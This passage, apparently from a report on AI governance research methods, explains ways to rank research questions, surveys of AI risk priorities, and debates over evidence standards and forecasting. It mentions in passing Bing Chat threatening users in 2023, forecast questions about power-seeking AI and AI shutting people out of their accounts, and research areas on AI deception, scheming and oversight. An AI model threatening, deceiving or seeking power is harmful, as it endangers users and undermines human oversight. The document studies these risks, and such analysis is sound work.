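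Publishers of an index can address this by showing the grades for each area, as the Future of Life Institute does, and reporting which positions change under other reasonable weights. Even a stable ranking leaves out things that a sentence can convey. According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that all four top companies had weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments, which readers couldn't learn from Anthropic's overall grade of C+.

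### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Best method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What should count as a harm or a right? | Conceptual analysis | Does the definition handle borderline cases? Has the researcher answered the main objections? |
| What does a rule require, and of whom? | Legal analysis | Did the analyst read the exceptions and confirm that the rule is in force? |
| Why did officials choose this rule? | Case study using interviews and documents | Does the evidence count against rival explanations? |
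| How common is a problem? | Measurement on a random sample | Is the measure valid, and how large is the error? |
| Did a rule change anything? | Randomised trial or natural experiment | Would the groups have been alike without the rule? |
| How likely is a harm that has never happened? | Risk model, with expert elicitation for missing inputs | Which assumptions drive the result? |
| What will happen by a given date? | Forecast | Can somebody score it afterwards? |
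| Which company does best overall? | Index that also shows separate scores | Does the order survive other weights? |

Most decisions raise several of these questions. North Carolina's plan, for example, recommends that by March 2027 the state tell people when it uses AI to decide whether they qualify for benefits. Lawyers could establish what the agencies would have to disclose and whether anyone could enforce that requirement. Interviews with claimants and caseworkers would show what people misunderstand, which would help researchers define adequate notice. Notice might count as adequate if claimants know that AI was involved and where to complain.

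A survey of about 385 randomly chosen claimants would then estimate, to within five percentage points, the share who had received adequate notice. If the state introduced disclosure in a random half of its counties first, researchers could also compare how many wrong decisions each half corrected. The precision of that comparison would depend more on the number of counties than on the number of claimants, because everyone in a county would get the same treatment. Interviewers could then visit the counties where disclosure had made no difference and ask caseworkers what had happened to the complaints.

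## Methods for ranking research questions by number

A state that could afford only one of those studies of notice would have to decide which was most worth doing. Funders of AI governance research choose among many more questions, and they can use three methods to rank them by number. (Whether such rankings should decide what gets funded is a separate dispute.)

| Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|
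| Scoring by importance, tractability and neglectedness | How big the problem is, how much progress extra work would bring, and how much people already spend on it |
| Cost-effectiveness estimate | The study's cost, its chance of success, the chance that someone acts on the result, and what that action is worth |
| Value of information | The available choices, what each is worth in every situation, how likely each situation is, and how accurate the study would be |

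### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, popularised this method. In its exact form, it multiplies three ratios:

benefit per extra dollar = (benefit / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in funding) × (% increase in funding / extra dollar)

The three ratios measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent $1 billion of harm, that doubling research spending would solve 10% of the problem, and that funders now spend $5 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 20% increase, so it would solve about 2% of the problem and prevent $20 million of harm. If funders already spent $50 million, the same $1 million would prevent only $2 million of harm.

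Researchers rarely have such figures, so they usually ask experts to rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The product no longer measures benefit per dollar, and even the ranking can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose a question about chip smuggling scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, while one about audits scores 3 and 3.3. The smuggling question ranks higher, with 10 to the audit question's 9.9. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 would reverse the order, giving the audit question 4.6 and the smuggling question 4.

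Neglectedness can also mislead, since a question may be neglected because earlier researchers tried it and got nowhere. A funder who rewards neglectedness without checking tractability is likely to favor projects with little chance of success.

### Cost-effectiveness estimates

A cost-effectiveness estimate tries to put real quantities back in:

benefit per dollar = P(study succeeds) × P(someone acts on it) × value of acting / cost

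If a $500,000 study has a 50% chance of a clear result, a legislature has a 10% chance of changing a law because of that result, and the change is worth $50 million, then the study returns $5 per dollar. If the legislature's chance of acting is only 1%, the study returns 50 cents per dollar. There is very little data on how often research changes laws, so the estimated return depends mostly on a guess about that chance.

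Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against ranking options by expected value estimates alone in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In one of his examples, a supporter of a charity that treats children for parasitic worms assumed that 26% of its spending was wasted, which raised the estimated cost of a year of healthy life from $3.40 to $4.60, still a low cost. This seemingly cautious adjustment allowed for waste but not for the possibility that the $3.40 estimate was badly wrong.

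*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option ranked first by estimated value usually turns out to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten studies are each worth 1, and the estimates of their value have a standard error of 5. The highest estimate will average about 8.7, because the study with the largest positive error ranks first.

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

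Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. People do this informally when they choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the combined value is an average weighted by precision (1 divided by the variance):

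adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked this out for GiveWell. Suppose research projects are typically worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough calculation then values one project at 10 with a standard error of 5, and a careful one values another at 3 with a standard error of 0.5:

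rough estimate: (1 + 10/25) / (1 + 1/25) ≈ 1.35

careful estimate: (1 + 3/0.25) / (1 + 1/0.25) = 2.6

The careful estimate now ranks higher, although it started at less than a third of the other. The adjustment sharply reduces extravagant estimates. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is as large as the estimate X itself, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). An estimate of 2 becomes 0.4, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. On this view, a claimed tiny chance of saving humanity is not enough on its own to put a project at the top of the list.

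The weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose the prior. Keeping its mean at 1 but widening it gives:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Rough estimate of 10 becomes | Careful estimate of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Someone who thinks research projects vary a lot in value will therefore still prefer the rough estimate of 10. The shape of the prior also matters. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10 practically impossible. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, as many funders believe, a prior with a longer tail would fit better and reduce high estimates less.

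Karnofsky acknowledged that it is hard to justify a prior for charities, because it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. A prior for research is also hard to justify, since nobody has measured what an average AI governance study achieves. Karnofsky concluded that people can rarely make the adjustment by formula alone and need intuition as well. The formula is still useful for showing how much a ranking depends on the prior.

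### Value of information

The value-of-information method starts from a decision. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies. Policy A is worth $10 million. Policy B has a 25% chance of being worth $30 million and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is $7.5 million. Without more research, the government should choose A.

If the government could find out for certain whether B works, it would choose B when it does and A when it doesn't:

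0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

Perfect information is therefore worth $5 million (15 − 10). No study of B can be worth more than that, so a funder can reject any study that costs more, without estimating its accuracy.

A real study makes mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works. It will be favourable with a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. After a favourable result, the chance that B works is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 57%. B is then worth about 17, so the government switches to it. After an unfavourable result, the chance is only about 8%, and the government stays with A. The expected outcome is

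0.20 × 30 + 0.65 × 10 = 12.5

so the study is worth 2.5.

If the study is right only 55% of the time, a favourable result raises the chance that B works from 25% to about 29%. B is then worth 8.7, still less than 10. The government chooses A whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing, even though it makes the government slightly better informed. In this example, a study has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth anything.

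Several weak studies can be worth something together even if each is worth nothing alone, so a funder who ranks studies one by one will miss their combined value. If three independent studies, each right 55% of the time, all favour B, the chance that B works rises to about 38% and the government should switch to B. Together, the three studies are worth about 0.15.

Information is also worth most when the decision is close. Perfect information would be worth 1 if B had a 5% chance of working, but 6.7 if B had a one-in-three chance, which would make the expected values of A and B equal. A funder should therefore ask which decisions are close, as well as which subjects are most uncertain.

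The calculation also assumes that the government acts on the result. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it will, the 80% study is worth 0.5 instead of 2.5.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions about AI are most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early events that would change people's estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used conditional trees, which are diagrams of events in which each outcome changes the probability of the ones that follow.

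McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070 and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 for any interview that led to one of the best questions. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, with detailed rules for judging whether each event had happened.

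Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the institute's earlier project on disagreement about AI, spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues used these forecasts and ratings from five colleagues standing in for worried experts to choose questions for a longer survey. The superforecasters then made fuller forecasts on 13 of the 75 questions and on ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions.

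The score for each question is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they would expect the answer to remove. For someone who gives extinction a probability P,

uncertainty = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)

For example, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They gave a 0.5% chance to "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, in which AI systems shut many people out of things such as their bank accounts or elections. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction to 10%. Learning whether it happens should reduce their uncertainty about extinction from 0.0079 to 0.0059 on average, so the question scores 25%, the size of that reduction.

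These were some of the average scores:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk (by 2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
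| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Best popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment (by mid-2027) | 0.3% | not asked |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions about later dates, they scored eleven times as high on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

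The comparison favours the interview questions, because the superforecasters helped filter them for informativeness and nobody filtered the popular questions that way. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two questions chosen at random from those that did badly in the first round. The superforecasters gave them 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular questions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the filter, which anyone could apply to existing questions with much less work than conducting 24 interviews.

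A panel of eight is also too small to rank the individual questions. The person who scored administrative disempowerment at 25% supplied most of its average, which would otherwise be about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but it lets one person decide which question comes first. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two questions, among either the superforecasters or the experts.

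People's answers also changed over time. For the later questions, the average probability the superforecasters gave the events rose from 19% in the quick round to 28% in the longer one. In a 2024 follow-up survey of seven of them, their average estimated probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey, because two people had revised their estimates. The seven also considered all 16 combinations of four events. They would raise their estimate of extinction almost elevenfold if all four happened and cut it by about 70% if none did.

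The study does show that interviews can produce questions that matter to experts and that forecasting sites have mostly missed, particularly about alignment and concrete harms. It includes the full wording of its questions, so other people can test them on larger groups. The first of the questions the panel rated will be settled in 2030, when researchers can check whether people change their minds as they said they would.

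Even a reliable score of this kind would not measure the value of information for a decision. The experts gave extinction a 17% chance on average. They would raise that to about 32% if administrative disempowerment occurred, and would still put it at about 10% or more if it did not. If a rule is worth its cost whenever the probability of extinction is above 1%, as in the earlier break-even example, these experts would support it in either case, so learning whether disempowerment will occur has no value for that decision. It could be very valuable to a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%.

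### Ranking goals for AI governance

Before ranking research, a funder needs some idea of what the research should help to achieve. Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described three bottlenecks that made it hard to find good grants:

- Few people were longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, and even fewer of those had the skills for AI governance.
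- Nobody knew which "intermediate goals" would bring high returns, or even do more good than harm.
- It was hard to design research projects that would clarify this and that people who weren't longtermists could carry out.

An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. Developing better malaria vaccines is an example from global health. In AI governance, even whether a goal would help or harm may be unclear. Warning governments about powerful AI might lead them to regulate it, or to race to build it. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser found very little agreement, even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk.

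This is a serious problem for scoring by importance, which can give a harmful goal the top score. Suppose a goal has a 55% chance of being worth 10 and a 45% chance of being worth −10. Pursuing it has an expected value of only 1, but finding out for certain whether it helps would be worth 4.5. In theory, then, researching the goal is worth more than pursuing it. But Muehlhauser warned that he and several others had attempted such research for years without clearly improving matters. A study that was right only 55% of the time would also, again, be worth nothing.

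Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Räuker and Aird asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", an overall plan for how humanity could get through the development of advanced AI safely. Of those asked, 107 replied, and this response rate of 47% is good for a survey of experts. But approval of funding is a weaker measure than cost-effectiveness, because it doesn't measure how much good the money would do or at what point more of it would stop helping.

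*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is now mainly of historical interest. One of its creators commented on the Alignment Forum version that the survey predated ChatGPT and other events that had greatly changed the field, so readers might notice odd omissions. The results were also hard to scrutinise at first because readers had to request access to the summary. According to a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version, anyone with the link can now open the summary.

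### Newer rankings

More recent exercises mostly rank technical work or risks. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, had 53 experts rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, excluding governance. For importance, experts rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

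The survey had no separate question about neglectedness, but the tractability question partly covers it, because an extra $10 million achieves less in an area that already has plenty of money. The two-year limit puts slower research at a disadvantage. Eight areas, including several in security engineering, scored high on importance but low on tractability at that scale.

Each area received only about five ratings on average, and some of the highest-ranked had three or four. The adjustment for weak estimates is easy to apply here. Suppose the average rating is 3.5, and give every area two extra ratings at that level:

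| Area | Ratings (importance / tractability) | Published promise | Adjusted promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 3 / 4 | 21.3 | 17.6 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 / 3 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 / 4 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 / 9 | 19.7 | 18.2 |
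| Tests of hacking ability | 4 / 4 | 19.1 | 16.7 |

Oversight of agents moves from fourth to first because nine people rated it. The 3.5 is an assumption, and with an average of 4 the original leader would stay just ahead. A funder choosing among these five areas should probably treat them as tied.

Experts also rated their own areas of expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many of them through their publications on those areas, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 named at least one area as both important and tractable. People who had left a field because they thought it hopeless would probably have given lower scores.

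*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks 24 risks instead of research areas, but it estimates each one with and without "pragmatic mitigations". That comparison is more useful to a funder than severity alone. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing to deploy AI) tied as the most severe risks if nothing changed. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophic harm within five years stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities but not for competitive dynamics. It also stayed above 10% for environmental harm, which was not among the five most severe risks. The survey doesn't include the cost of the mitigations, so it can't show which would be the best use of money.

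Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 experts and ranked priorities separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, while a public collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. None of the three most cost-effective priorities was among the ten most important. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most important priorities tend to need large institutions, governments or deep technical research, whereas the most cost-effective ones are basic shared tools. A small foundation should probably start with the cost-effectiveness list, and a government with the importance list.

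Standards for testing AI security by simulated attack ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, a company that sells such tests, employs three of the researchers, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that co-produced the work, asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone with a financial interest. Having people with no such interest repeat the exercise would be a stronger check.

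## The dispute over quantitative standards in choosing research

A funder who has ranked research questions by number still has to decide whether to follow the ranking. Arguments about this often mix up three claims:

- Researchers in AI governance should do more quantitative work.
- Funders should give less money to work that rests on weak evidence.
- Funders should rank projects by numerical estimates of their value.

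People can support any one of three proposals and reject the others: doing more empirical research, requiring a minimum standard of evidence for funding, and ranking projects by number. Barnard and Robertson, whose list of research agendas covers most of the field, want more high-quality empirical work. But many of their questions call for case studies, and they don't suggest cutting anyone's funding or ranking projects by number. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises funders for supporting work on AI risk without good evidence, and criticises made-up numbers just as strongly. One critic in the comments would instead compare causes by expected value, without requiring a minimum standard of evidence for any of them.

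Choosing projects by expected value conflicts with requiring a minimum standard of evidence. Anyone can calculate an expected value for a project, however little they know about it, but a minimum standard excludes projects with too little evidence before the calculation starts.

### Evidence for a law and evidence for a study

A government needs better evidence to pass a law than a funder needs to pay for a study of it. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million, has a 20% chance of working, and would prevent $300 million of harm if it did. On average it would lose $40 million, so the government should not pass it yet. But a study that settled the question would be worth $40 million, because it would give the government a 20% chance of gaining $200 million. Evidence that is much too weak to justify the rule can therefore easily justify a $1 million study. (This is the value of information again,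 and it assumes that the government acts on the result.)

The Forum essay's writer accepts much of this, agreeing in the comments that an interesting but uncertain result is a good reason to fund more research, since it is useful to learn whether the result is true. The writer adds that AI research already has plenty of money. The critic replies that little of that money goes towards understanding how AI will affect society.

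A funder who supported only questions with strong evidence behind them would mostly pay for answers people already had. Funders can still reasonably ask for evidence that a study would work. For example, a sample-size calculation can show that a trial is too small to answer its question, however important the question is.

### Stories, home-made models and mismatched evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to three ways of arguing that very powerful AI is close: telling stories, building home-made predictive models, and citing evidence that really supports some other claim.

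Stories persuade because each event seems to follow from the one before, but that only matters if the real world works the same way. In a parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to turn lead into gold. One essayist took the gold to stand for godlike AI, which the essayist thinks is impossible to build. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for making AI safe, and the king for an AI that kills everyone. A story isn't evidence for a conclusion if readers can also draw the opposite conclusion from it.

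The writer compares home-made models to the forecasts made when a city council plans a railway. Politicians who want the railway predict many passengers and new jobs, and their opponents predict few. Few residents know enough about traffic modelling to tell which assumptions are unreasonable. The writer therefore advises non-experts to be very sceptical of any predictive model without academic consensus behind it, including the AI 2027 timelines model.

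The complaint about mismatched evidence concerns METR's time horizon, among other things. The writer argues that a measure based mostly on software tasks shows nothing about progress in other areas.

The writer doesn't insist on peer review, but wants results to withstand wider scrutiny and be replicated before they guide decisions. This standard applies to drastic measures aimed specifically at AI, but not to cheap, general preparation for a crisis, such as Finland's policy of keeping society's critical functions running whatever happens.

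The criticism of AI 2027 was partly right, since corrections to the model moved its main date by more than two years. But outsiders could find the errors because the forecasters had published their code, and an intuition can't be checked that way. Requiring academic consensus would also rule out most of the criticism, since, as one commenter pointed out, the essay's case against the model relies on two blog posts.

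The point about mismatched evidence is still valid, but it is now a weaker reason to doubt that progress is broad, because the best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many kinds of test, has kept rising. The writer would probably reply that companies can train their models for any benchmark.

Barnard and Robertson want more quantitative research for a different reason. They expected the United States to regulate AI mainly through NIST standards, but the effect of those standards on accidents was unknown, as was the effect of federal regulation in general. They also want to know whether changes in liability law made accidents rarer in industries like oil, where accidents are large but infrequent, and whether terrorist attacks became more common as the internet spread, which would test the idea that easier access to information leads to more attacks. These studies would use data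 from outside AI, so researchers could start now, but the results might not apply to AI.

Some people complain more broadly that online forums such as LessWrong, where much AI safety research first appears, have no agreed standards of rigour. They argue that researchers therefore gain status by announcing new research directions, inventing terms, using impressive mathematics that leads to no useful claim, and pleasing insiders. This is plausible, but they offer no data.

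Metrics don't solve the problem, because researchers then gain status by scoring well on them. Casper and colleagues' paper on evidence-based policy cites an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The values in those papers were overwhelmingly about system performance, and far less about users' rights or ethics. Machine learning has more metrics than almost any other field, yet most developers of language-model benchmarks don't use statistical tests to compare models.

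### Why a court ignores some good evidence

Strict standards can be worthwhile even when they exclude good evidence. One analyst who is very worried about AI compares science to a court, which ignores rumours about where a defendant was, even though a rumour shifts the odds a little. Scientists are similarly slow to accept arguments that haven't been through experiments, replication and criticism. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged.

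Strict standards cause delay, but they let people with different assumptions and interests agree on the results that meet them. It is much easier to check whether a researcher preregistered an experiment than whether the researcher is unbiased. The analyst also thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI rules. Yet the analyst fears that strict standards could be fatal in the case of AI, which is changing faster than scientists can study it. For example, the design of METR's trial with programmers stopped working as the AI tools improved.

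Courts also require stronger evidence for some decisions than for others. The police can get a search warrant on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction, partly because a search does less damage if the suspect is innocent. Paying for a study is like a search, and banning a type of AI is more like a conviction. The comparison doesn't extend to the burden of proof, which falls on the prosecution in a criminal court. In AI governance, there is no agreed rule about whether it should fall on AI companies or on their critics.

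### Evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that before governments adopt highly committal policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", in words that Casper and colleagues quote. This leaves room for less committal policies, and people who make the case for evidence-based AI policy don't generally want governments to sit and wait. They want governments to speed up the production of evidence in several ways:

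- encourage developers and outsiders to test models before release, and to say who paid for the tests and how much access the testers had
- make large companies publish more about their safety practices
- collect reports of harm after release, as the United States does for serious cyberattacks
- protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, since companies' terms of service can currently get them banned or sued

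They also suggest agreeing in advance on how governments should respond to particular findings. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help amateurs make weapons could still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can. This may be the most useful idea in the debate, because nobody has to change their mind first.

"Evidence-based" does not have to mean "numerical". Health officials usually mean randomised trials and observational data when they ask for evidence, while economic policymakers also accept theory and forecasts. Supporters of evidence-based AI policy also acknowledge that industries have abused the idea, as tobacco companies did when they used inconclusive studies to delay rules on smoking.

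Casper and colleagues rely much more on that history. They print three unlabelled quotations that call for more evidence and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about a Californian AI bill. The three are hard to tell apart. This shows that people can abuse calls for more evidence, but not that such calls are wrong about AI. By 1965 the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas evidence on the most extreme risks from AI is much thinner.

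Casper and colleagues also found the four milestones in Bommasani's 2024 essay too vague to act on, and objected that the essay didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 contributors. A longer version of the argument, published in 2025, largely addresses both complaints by proposing specific policies and listing many of the contributors' ties.

The two sides now disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and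 reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States each had one, a government institute that studies AI. California has since required developers to report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues call the cost of process rules practically negligible, but their example is registration, which is only paperwork. An independent risk assessment of every advanced model would cost much more, and their main answer to that objection is that leading companies had already promised to do such things.

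### Studying what is easy to count

Casper and colleagues also object that a high standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of harms that are much harder to study than others. This objection applies to research funding as much as to laws. For example, developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make insulting statements about a group of people, and researchers can easily count such statements. The same model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect and may affect more people.

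Suppose two harms are equally common, but researchers can detect 80% of the cases of one and 10% of the other. A funder who divides money in proportion to recorded cases will spend eight times as much on the first. The extra money will probably improve the methods for detecting it and widen the gap.

Evidence can also be missing for reasons unrelated to measurement. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Fairness researchers have mostly worked with Western ideas about race and gender, and so have paid less attention to caste in India. Past results also give no warning of some harms. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped to persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. *Challenger* is only partly a case of missing evidence, because the warnings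 were evidence too, of a kind that counted for less than a run of successes.

Supporters of any neglected topic can say that its harms are too subtle to measure, so funders need a way to tell good cases from bad ones. One way is to fund a definition and a small qualitative study first, then a measure. If the researchers still can't describe what they would expect to see if the harm were real, the funder can reasonably stop funding the work.

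### Waiting is also a choice

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

The Forum essay quotes the 2025 edition's account of the dilemma as an example of people claiming that evidence isn't necessary, and objects to emotive phrases such as "impending risk". This is a poor reading of the passage, which is about acting on limited evidence rather than none. The 2026 edition no longer uses "impending risk" in describing the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media, for instance, but for risks from future capabilities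 it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Which mistake is worse depends on how burdensome a measure is and how easily people can reverse it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A high standard of evidence would have counted against adding them, since nobody had shown that the models did help. But the companies could remove the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary. Laws are harder to undo, and Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums suggests that a law passed on weak evidence could last for decades.

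In the comments on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a critic argued that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may have no better evidence behind it. The writer replied that funders who don't fund AI work can spend the money on causes with good evidence of benefit, such as global health. This is a strong reply for a donor but less helpful to a legislature, which has to decide what to do about AI regardless of what it spends on global health.

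The critic then pointed out that knowing a value precisely doesn't make it high. If one share will almost certainly return 1–2% and another will return anything from 0% to 10%, the first is safer, but the second probably has the higher average return. The critic agreed that funders should shrink uncertain estimates, and that supporters of work on AI risk often fail to. Another commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a cause with ten times the uncertainty should count for a hundredth as much. Under the usual shrinkage formula, with a prior centred on zero, the adjustment could be at most a hundredfold. If the more certain estimate's error is a tenth of the prior's spread, the less certain estimate should count for about half as much.

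The writer and the critic still disagree about whether evidence below a certain standard should count for little or for nothing. The writer wants a minimum standard because otherwise a creationist could call the complexity of life "limited evidence" for a designer and demand action on it. The critic would give such evidence almost no weight. Weighing is better in principle because it uses more information, but a minimum standard is more practical for people who can't judge the evidence themselves and have to deal with motivated advocates, like the residents in the railway example.

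### Has forecasting been worth the money?

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold called on effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and said it had produced no tangible gains. Forecasting is among the most quantitative kinds of AI governance research, so the critic was demanding evidence from quantitative researchers themselves.

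The critic compared forecasting to blockchain because the fans of each go looking for problems it could solve. The critic argued that forecasting survives because effective altruists enjoy it and it has become part of their culture. Betting on forecasting may have made sense when it was new and might have had a huge payoff, but, in the critic's view, funders who make such bets also have to drop the ones that fail. The critic expected that if forecasting were useful, it would attract money for answering important questions, but saw most of the money go to platforms and tools.

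The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied with examples of how its work has been used. The institute says it has confidentially informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials. In a public example, the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, launched a call for better AI benchmarks partly because of the institute's persuasion tournament, which the funder's announcement cites. Participants in the tournament expected most existing benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. They still badly underestimated how soon AI would reach particular scores, so forecasts can be useful even when they are inaccurate.

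The institute also says that major reports for policymakers use its work. At least one does, since Bengio and colleagues include forecasts they developed with the institute. But a citation doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. One commenter suggested that the institute had made companies' policies worse, because superforecasters give such low probabilities of extinction. The institute's chief executive replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree.

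In its reply, the institute admits that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress in AI, and that it has not yet identified whose forecasts to trust. It also admits that few of the experts it surveys expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it hard to test that view against more cautious ones.

The critic's own examples don't all meet the standard of tangible results. Hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and some 200,000 lives saved from malaria clearly do, but AI legislation that has "passed or almost passed" does not, because a law is only a step towards safety and almost nobody has measured whether AI laws reduce harm. Counting a bill that almost passed as a result would also mean counting a forecast that helped to launch a funding programme. The critic also gives no evidence for the theory that forecasting survives as a cultural habit, but deserves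 some credit for arguing against an activity that had brought them money and status.

The institute asks other people to replace vague beliefs about AI with specific forecasts that anyone can check, but its own claim, "We affected important decisions", is vague, and outsiders can't check it. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details, but it doesn't make the claim more credible to outsiders. The institute does show its case studies to its funders, who aren't neutral because they would like to think that their grants worked.

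The institute could test itself with its own methods. Officials would write down what they planned to do and how confident they were, both before and after a study. An independent auditor could read the confidential answers and publish how often the plans changed. This would show whether forecasts affect decisions, though not whether the decisions improved. A randomised trial could show more. One participant in the discussion, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, said they were running one.

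The same participant was confident that organisations which together spend more than $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year, and recovering $100 million would take ten years. If they made that 1% of spending 10% more effective, it would take one year. Nobody has measured either percentage, so this calculation can't settle the argument.

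The critic is right that the public record doesn't show gains worth $100 million, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because hardly anybody has looked for them. The chief executive compares the institute to think tanks and data projects such as Epoch AI, and says that most attempts to evaluate such work have been disappointing. A funder who cut all work without demonstrated gains would therefore have to cut much of AI governance research too.

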